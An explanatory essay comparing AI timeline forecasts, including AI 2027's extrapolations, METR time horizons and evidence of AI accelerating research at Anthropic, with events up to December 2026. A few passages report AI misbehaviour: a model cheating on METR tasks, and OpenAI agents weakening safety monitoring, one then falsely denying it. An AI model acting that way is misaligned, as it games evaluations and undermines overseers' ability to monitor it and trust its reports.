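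Aschenbrenner also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", removing practical limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. A person would also do badly on a hard maths problem if they had to answer instantly, without scratch paper. He thought that letting models reason at length, operate a computer and remember their earlier work would turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues.

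The first two of these have largely happened, since reasoning models and computer-using agents are now ordinary products, but lasting memory hasn't. Karpathy and Sutskever see that gap as a research problem, whereas Aschenbrenner expected companies to remove it along with the other limits. Much of the difference between the 2027 and 2035 forecasts depends on who is right about gaps like this one.

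The sum also measures effort, which only the comparison with schoolchildren connects to ability, and more accurate inputs wouldn't fix that weakness. The low end of Aschenbrenner's range, three orders of magnitude, is at most two-thirds of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and nobody knows how far up the school system that would take a model. He named the shortage of training data as a serious uncertainty. He also thought the pace couldn't last far into the 2030s, because companies can multiply their spending by ten only a few times before they run out of money, so if the forecast isn't met this decade, a much later date becomes more likely.

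He argued that once AI could do a researcher's work, companies could run many millions of copies and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into about a year. *AI 2027* tried to quantify each step of that process.

### From task length to a superhuman coder

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. It gives the model tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take over each. A model with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people 15 minutes. That was the figure for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 in March 2025, and it was where Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, started their extrapolation for *AI 2027*. If h is the current horizon, H the horizon that a superhuman coder needs and d the doubling time, then

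time needed = d × log₂(H/h)

Jurkovic and Lifland estimated that the time horizon doubles every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. Reaching that from 15 minutes takes ten doublings, or 45 months, which gives a date of December 2028. Lifland required about 20,000 hours, or ten years of work, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. This takes 16.3 doublings and moves the date to April 2031.

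The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times. METR's data suggested 3.5 months if the trend began in 2024 and seven months if it began in 2019. In the last two columns, each doubling is assumed to take 10% less time than the one before.

| First doubling takes | 250 hours, steady | 20,000 hours, steady | 250 hours, accelerating | 20,000 hours, accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | February 2028 | December 2029 | February 2027 | August 2027 |
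| 4.5 months | December 2028 | April 2031 | August 2027 | April 2028 |
| 7 months | January 2031 | September 2034 | End of 2028 | December 2029 |

With steady doubling, no combination reaches the target in 2027. Lifland gave the accelerating version a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. They reasoned that someone who can manage a one-month project needs little extra skill for a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is harder. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total. The time horizon then becomes infinite at the end of 2028, so it hardly matters how long a horizon the coder needs. The forecast depends mostly on this assumption, and the evidence for it was a recent increase in speed that Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged rested on few data points.

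Their full simulation also added four months for making the coder fast and cheap, and assumed that AI would speed up research along the way. In December 2025 they disclosed an error in the code for that speed-up. In their example, AI should have made research 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code calculated 3.06 times. The error made the model's median about nine months too early.

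### FutureSearch's longer estimate

In their second method, Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated that around 2026 AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can score. They then listed what a model that performed that well would still be unable to do in a real lab, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

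FutureSearch applied this method and got much later dates. The median estimates for all the gaps add up to about 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch, though adding medians gives only a rough total. FutureSearch expected models to reach long time horizons slightly sooner than the other two did. But it thought they would take 18 months to learn to work without tests or other automatic feedback, compared with Lifland's six and Jurkovic's three. It also allowed 11 months for coping with large code bases, where the other two allowed three.

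FutureSearch gave an example of the difficulty in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, where even making one piece of code run faster requires somebody to choose an approach, divide the work among a team of agents and combine the results. This is close to Karpathy's view that models improve fastest where a computer can score the result.

FutureSearch's overall median was 2033, and Jurkovic's was 2028. Lifland, the main timeline forecaster for *AI 2027*, had a median of 2030 because he allowed some chance that his own models were wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

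### The research-speed multiplier

The second half of *AI 2027* explains how coding leads to superintelligence. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) defined a multiplier for progress in AI software, meaning algorithms and training data. A multiplier of five means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. They assumed that a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and that nobody increased the computing power used for training after that.

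| Stage | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next stage | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

In the second stage, for example, people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman researcher to a superintelligent one. At a multiplier of 25 throughout, this would take nine months. But the multiplier grows as the AI improves, and if it rises exponentially from 25 to 250 over those 19 years' worth of progress, the time is

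19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln(250/25) ≈ 0.3 years

or a little under four months, which matches the gap between July and November in the table.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were more cautious about the first multiplier than it may seem. They supposed that superhuman coders would make writing code about 100 times as fast but overall progress only five times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and choose what to try next. If coding took up half their time, making it instantaneous would only double the pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that labs would do better by reorganising their work around fast coding.

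The later numbers are much less certain. The 80% range for the 95 years runs from 2.4 years to a million, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In a disclaimer they added in December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that the forecast relied substantially on intuition because there was too little evidence for a better method. The model is therefore most useful for working out what follows from a given set of opinions, and it can't persuade anyone who holds different ones.

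### Later, then sooner

The group's medians moved as follows. AGI in the table means AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
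| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

Lifland's forecast dates moved later during 2025, partly because he corrected the model and partly because of a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The group replaced the model at the end of the year.

Press coverage of the new model drew wide attention to 2034, a forecast date for superintelligence that some readers mistook for the date when AI would write all the code. It was about three years later than Kokotajlo's median for AGI and much closer to Lifland's. All of these forecasts are now out of date.

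The AI Futures Project explained that in April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimates of the doubling time and of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Lifland moved his forecast about as much as Kokotajlo did, from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

By August the group no longer relied on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would accelerate. They preferred to replace it with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. They extrapolated the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no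 difference.

Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027.

The starting point is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026, but a METR study had found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to join a study where they sometimes had to work without it. If 1.04 were correct, the same extrapolation would end in spring 2030. Even a very large error in the starting point therefore moves the date by only about two years, so this method is more robust than the first, provided that the doubling time holds.

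### The evidence from Anthropic

The November revision was much larger than the others. In August, Lifland had expected an Automated Coder in January 2030. In November, he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027.

Lifland and colleagues cited a METR report as the biggest single reason. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

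From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2 to the power of 0.8, which is about 1.74.) By their reckoning, this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the same group had judged in August that progress was running behind the scenario. They then used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

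| What the method extrapolates | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing experiments, growing at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up of AI software research and development from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
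| The group's full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These results agree fairly well, but several of the methods depend on data from the same company, so the agreement is weaker evidence than five independent forecasts would be. The last date is also fragile, because the model gave a later one when the group kept only simulations that also matched a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

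Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why doubling the overall rate of progress is more impressive than it sounds. If training compute grows at its usual rate and normally supplies half of all progress, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, researchers have to work nine times as fast, because only the square root of their speed-up counts. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts this figure at four to nine, then raises it to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold speed-up.

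The evidence has serious gaps. METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of what the investigators found most informative. Different ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. He still thinks the main finding is significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

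The result also surprised almost everyone who had made a forecast. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the group's own model had put the chance of a 1.7 speed-up by November below 4%.

A surprise of that size could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. If METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, someone who started at 4% should raise the probability to only 25%. If the false-alarm rate were 2% instead, the probability would rise to 62%. How far to revise a forecast therefore depends on the reliability of evidence that outsiders can't see. Lifland and colleagues had other reasons to doubt their model and looked for faults in it, but they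 published quickly and called that analysis highly preliminary.

### More experiments or faster researchers

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that faster growth in compute for experiments remains a possible explanation. If that compute grew at twice its normal rate, Anthropic's overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but he now thinks it very likely that Anthropic did increase its compute for experiments, because a lab has good reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive.

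Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports of their own productivity. He calculates that if AI really made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues, or 30% of their team's computing power, to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that this implies AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%.

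However, that comparison understates AI's total contribution, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing its latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, rather than with no AI. They also work for a different company. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is probably larger than 12%, though not by much. He takes Google DeepMind's recent return to the frontier as further evidence, since its research seems less automated than Anthropic's.

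Defenders of the *AI 2027* scenario responded to the general worry that a shortage of computing power would hold research back. According to the wiki page *AI 2027*, which cites the blog Astral Codex Ten, they replied that better researchers also get more out of the same chips. They said about half of AI's progress since 2020 had come from better algorithms, so making algorithms improve ten times as fast would make overall progress five times as fast, even without more chips. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks computing power sets a fixed limit on how fast AI can progress, but it doesn't help much with Tadepalli's objection, which is about how much of the present speed-up comes from AI.

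He also questions the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything. Lifland and colleagues treat this as one more stage of AI research and give it a 35% to 65% chance of happening before 2028. People with long timelines often think AI would first need data from fields where results are slow to arrive or hard to judge. METR's report covers only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds.

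In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two sides. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### What still divides Kokotajlo and Erdil

When Kokotajlo and Erdil met on Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, Erdil said they differed mainly over a software-only singularity, in which AIs make AI research far more efficient with a roughly fixed stock of chips and real-world data. The improved AIs then do the same again, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks this is more than 50% likely before 2029, while Erdil thinks the evidence supports only about 20%.

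Kokotajlo's forecast depends on two things happening. Labs have to automate AI research completely, which he considers slightly more likely than not in 2027 and possible in 2028 or 2029. Progress then has to accelerate greatly, which he also thinks is more likely than not. His forecast can exceed 50% only if he is fairly confident of both. For example, an 80% chance of automation in time and a 65% chance of a large acceleration would give 52%. Someone who agreed with him about automation but gave the acceleration only a 25% chance would arrive at 20%, which is Erdil's figure.

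The numbers in *AI 2027* show why the second step matters so much. The work that people would need to do to reach the next stage grows about fivefold each time, from four years to 19 to 95, while the multiplier grows at least as fast, from five to 25 to 250. If each stage ran only at its initial multiplier, the three stages would take just under two years. If the multiplier only doubled at each stage, from five to ten to 20, they would take about seven and a half years, and each stage would be longer than the last. Both versions assume that AI has completely automated research, but only in the first does AI get better at research faster than research gets harder.

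No lab has yet run the process long enough to find out. A year of faster progress at Anthropic shows that AI can help, but human researchers were still involved and the company was still adding chips. Kokotajlo expects present weaknesses, such as models' need for huge amounts of data, to disappear quickly once research accelerates. Karpathy and Sutskever see such weaknesses as reasons human-level AI could take longer to build. The two sides can therefore agree about what today's models lack and still differ by several years on when they expect the same milestone.

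Even Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is long only by recent standards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalled in an April 2025 essay that claiming human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century used to be bold and to require strong evidence. One of her examples was a 2016 analysis that took thousands of words to justify a chance of at least 10% that advanced AI would arrive by 2036. Karpathy's ten-year forecast ends at about the same time, and in 2025 people called him a sceptic for it.

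## How the forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

Nobody can yet say whether Karpathy's forecast of a decade or Kokotajlo's of 2027 was better, since neither date has arrived. But all the forecasters also made claims about what AI could or couldn't do before then, and events have already tested many of those. People who expected fast progress have mostly been right, and sometimes too cautious, about work that a computer can check, while the sceptics have a better record on all other work.

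### How long a task a model can finish

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes at a given success rate. The AI Futures Project has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

For each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR averages the times of the people who succeed, then gives an agent built on the model six attempts. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

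P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 80% of the time where (t/h)ᵇ equals a quarter. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, that length was about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (*tdko's Shortform*, 2025). In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best 80% horizon reached three hours in April (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress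 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons* had found the same pace early in 2026 and predicted a slowdown that year or the next, once RL took up a large share of the labs' computing power. There was no sign of a slowdown by November. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gave longer doubling times of 135 days for 2025 and about 210 days historically.

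These figures can be used to check the extrapolation behind *AI 2027*. Lifland and Jurkovic started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025, which has to double 3.6 times to reach three hours. At their steady rate of 4.5 months per doubling, it would have reached three hours in July 2026, or in late May if each doubling was 10% quicker than the last. It actually did so in April. The scenario's own graph showed faster growth, though. One reader of tdo's post took the graph to show four hours by the end of 2025, which was too early by at least several months.

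### What a time horizon leaves out

METR warned in 2026 that it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so the estimate for a strong model depended on a handful of results. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR added much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates, because paying experts to spend weeks on a test is expensive.

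Cheating also makes the figures harder to interpret. In June METR couldn't settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes.

Errors in the human times matter less for forecasting than they might seem to, because an error that affects all models equally cancels out when one compares an older model with a newer one. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

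A bigger problem for the short forecasts is that increasing task length by the same multiple isn't always equally hard for models. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks lasting from two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for models, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the speed-up that Lifland and Jurkovic saw in early 2025 may have come from models moving through this easier range. But the best models' time horizons at 50% success had already passed 30 minutes by then, so this can't explain the fast growth since.

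A model with a two-hour horizon also has very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed third. METR's times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code might need much less time. An eight-hour horizon therefore falls short of a day's work from an experienced colleague.

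### New mathematics

FrontierMath, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard problems with known answers. The best models solved 40% of them at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected, and 97% for 2030.

Solving problems with known answers doesn't prove that a model can make discoveries. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carried a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though Todd notes that formally validating the result could take several years. By October, he writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important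 open problems. In November mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed.

OpenAI's less famous proof about matrix multiplication may be the most telling test of LeCun's argument. According to Andreas Maier's report in November, it established that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n to the power of 2.25 operations. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, and a system that only repeated what experts had written would have been more likely to agree with them. LeCun now exempts mathematics and software from his complaint that AI replays existing knowledge, and this proof is evidence that the exemption is necessary.

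Formalisation tests a different ability. It means rewriting a human proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic published a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. In October the company Axiom Math announced that its agents had taken 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof fills about 15,000 pages. They found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. This work contains little new mathematics, but the agents had to get a very long text exactly right. By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, their chance of success would have been practically zero. They succeeded because the checker rejects a wrong step as soon as an agent writes it.

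Success in mathematics doesn't show how AI will perform in fields without an equivalent checker. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress and found one mainly in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much in work whose results are harder to check.

### Work without an answer key

METR tested such work in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design a new AI test that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at judging the quality of philosophical arguments.

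However, the models are improving at the design task. Faisal reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, whereas Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate the rate of improvement, which is probably the most important missing number in the dispute.

Epoch AI ran a test close to Karpathy's intern test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models real tasks from their own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

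Most of the mistakes were errors of judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style. In October 2025 Karpathy had complained that agents couldn't use a computer properly, but these failures had little to do with computer use.

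Newer models haven't passed either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for an employee. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, which makes the result look slightly worse for the models than it is. Ethan Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, nonetheless called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using a definition that covers most intellectual tasks on a computer but leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs.

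The largest claimed gap between tests and real work is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by the writer Ramez Naam (2026), who used figures OpenAI and Google had published about tasks from their own staff. Faisal gives the 80% horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculated that METR-style horizons for the same models were 41 and 33 times as long, and that the *AI 2027* curve was more than 110 times as long.

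Naam's comparison probably exaggerates the gap. METR hadn't measured these models, so he converted their scores on Epoch's index of many benchmarks into horizons. The conversion gives the best model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, but in October Todd still thought six hours by the end of the year was about right. Even so, six hours is more than 20 times as long as 16 minutes.

Some of the tasks that staff set may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. On a curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, this would make the measured 80% horizon five times shorter than if every task were possible.

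Whether the gap is growing matters more for a timeline than its size. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's test results in 18 months. Naam says real-work horizons are growing far more slowly, and that the gap roughly tripled in the four months from June. But on METR's trend, its measured horizons would grow only about 2.2-fold in four months, so if OpenAI's real horizon grew at all, some of the tripling must come from the conversion. Four months of data from one company also can't support a strong conclusion. If slower growth on real work continued for a year or two, it would be the best evidence yet for Karpathy's forecast of a decade.

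### Unreliable agents, clumsy robots and poor memory

Fortune counted 19 cases of agents misbehaving that OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026. Later that month, ABC News reported two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

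OpenAI published the nineteen cases without saying how many tasks its agents had completed, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. But they show a kind of failure that a higher test score wouldn't necessarily remove. An intern who can finish a week's work but sometimes switches off the security cameras to do it isn't employable. The cases therefore support Karpathy's view that agents take longer to become dependable than to become capable, though they don't show how much longer.

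Robots lag further behind. In 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots could tidy kitchens that were new to them, but they made many mistakes. In October 2026, LeCun still contrasted AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with housework. None of the short-timeline forecasts depends on robots improving first. Kokotajlo expects automated AI researchers to arrive before capable robots and then speed up work on them.

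Products have improved little at lasting learning. Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, said in November that he had argued for a year and a half that models were less productive because they lacked "basic learning capabilities". His example was an unfamiliar video game, which people master quickly and models don't. Mantell and Stewart report that in the six months to October, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. That progress came from new generations of models, whereas a person gets better by playing.

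### The claims, scored

The table applies the same standard to both sides. "Borne out so far" means that a claim about what AI can't do is still true but could become false at any time. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software.

| Forecaster | Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Chatbots will learn to reason at length and use computers | Both are ordinary products | Borne out |
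| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027 | METR doubted in September 2026 that Anthropic's best model could | Open |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% | Contradicted, too early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, as one reader took its graph | Three hours in April 2026 | Contradicted, too early |
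| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The biggest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026 | Anthropic had about $65 billion | Contradicted, too low |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Full automation of coding, then superintelligence, within 2027 | Not yet due | Open |
| LeCun, March 2024 | Language models are not good for mathematics | AI has solved famous open problems | Contradicted |
| LeCun, March 2024 | No robot can learn to clear a table as a ten-year-old can | He could repeat the point in October 2026 | Borne out so far |
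| LeCun, February 2026 | Superintelligence won't come through language models | No superintelligence of any kind exists | Open |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | It will take years for agents to speed up AI research much | METR estimates that they already do at Anthropic | Contradicted |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | Agents that could replace an intern are about ten years away | No model met Epoch's standard in November 2026 | Open |
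| Karpathy, October 2025 | Economic growth will stay at about 2% even after AGI | AGI in his sense doesn't exist yet | Open |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Scaling will keep bringing improvements | Horizons kept doubling | Borne out |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Something important will still be missing | Judgement and lasting learning lag | Borne out so far |

Counting the rows wouldn't be a fair way to compare the forecasts. A claim that AI can't yet do something stays correct until AI does it, whereas a forecast with a date can fail only once the date arrives. LeCun's statement about robots has been correct for years, but it doesn't include a prediction of when that will change. Sutskever's claim about "something important" is even harder to disprove, because he hasn't said what it is. The claim would clearly fail only if today's methods produced a system that learned as well as a person.

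*AI 2027* is hard to score because it missed in both directions. It predicted that benchmark scores would rise sooner than they did and that money would arrive later than it did. Todd, citing the AI Futures Project, says that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, and he considers this one of the most accurate records of any forecast. If that pace held, events that the scenario places 24 months after publication would happen 27 to 34 months after it, and full automation of coding would move from March 2027 to between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. But the scenario's later stages depend on AI speeding up research, and the first 18 months hardly tested that assumption.

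Two results from METR bear on that speed-up. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a computer can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people were randomly given either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 got as far in 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. That is a large gain from one model to the other, but gains come most easily on this kind of task, where progress can be measured simply by timing the program.

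The table lists Karpathy's ten-year forecast as open, although he has abandoned part of the reasoning behind it. If agents still can't replace an intern in 2033 because they lack judgement, he will have been nearly right about the date but wrong about how much agents would help AI research in the meantime.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd set out to check his own record. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype. That August he joined LEAP, a forecasting panel, and made numerical predictions that he could compare with those of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). He also included public statements by AI company leaders in the comparison.

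Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that things they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

Most forecasters expected models to reach an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, but they reached it eight months earlier. Forecasters also expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year early. He and most others correctly predicted that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

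Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed it would partly return to its old pace. He also misread how scores rise. If a model's odds of solving a problem grow by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

Todd's comparison has limits that favour the optimists. Progress was fast throughout the period, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have scored well, even without any insight. The ranking could reverse in a slow period. The questions also overlap a great deal, because one better model raises the scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks together. Five correct forecasts about those tests are therefore much weaker evidence than five independent ones. Todd also chose which statements by company leaders to include, whereas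 the panel's members had all answered the same questions.

Among the forecasters who had left the leading labs, Kokotajlo does well in Todd's comparison because of *AI 2027*. Karpathy's forecast of a decade and LeCun's "possibly not" in his lifetime are hard to score this way, since neither implies a particular figure for 2026. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's success in mathematics, which he predicted in July 2025. The academic Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given a Millennium-level result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

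### How much former insiders know

Experience inside a lab is most useful when it is recent. Aschenbrenner left OpenAI in April 2024, before the company released its first reasoning model, and soon afterwards correctly predicted that chatbots would reason at length and use computers. He may have seen early work on both, though published research already suggested these developments. Karpathy had left OpenAI more than a year before he described agents as unhelpful, and he changed his mind within months by using products that anyone could buy.

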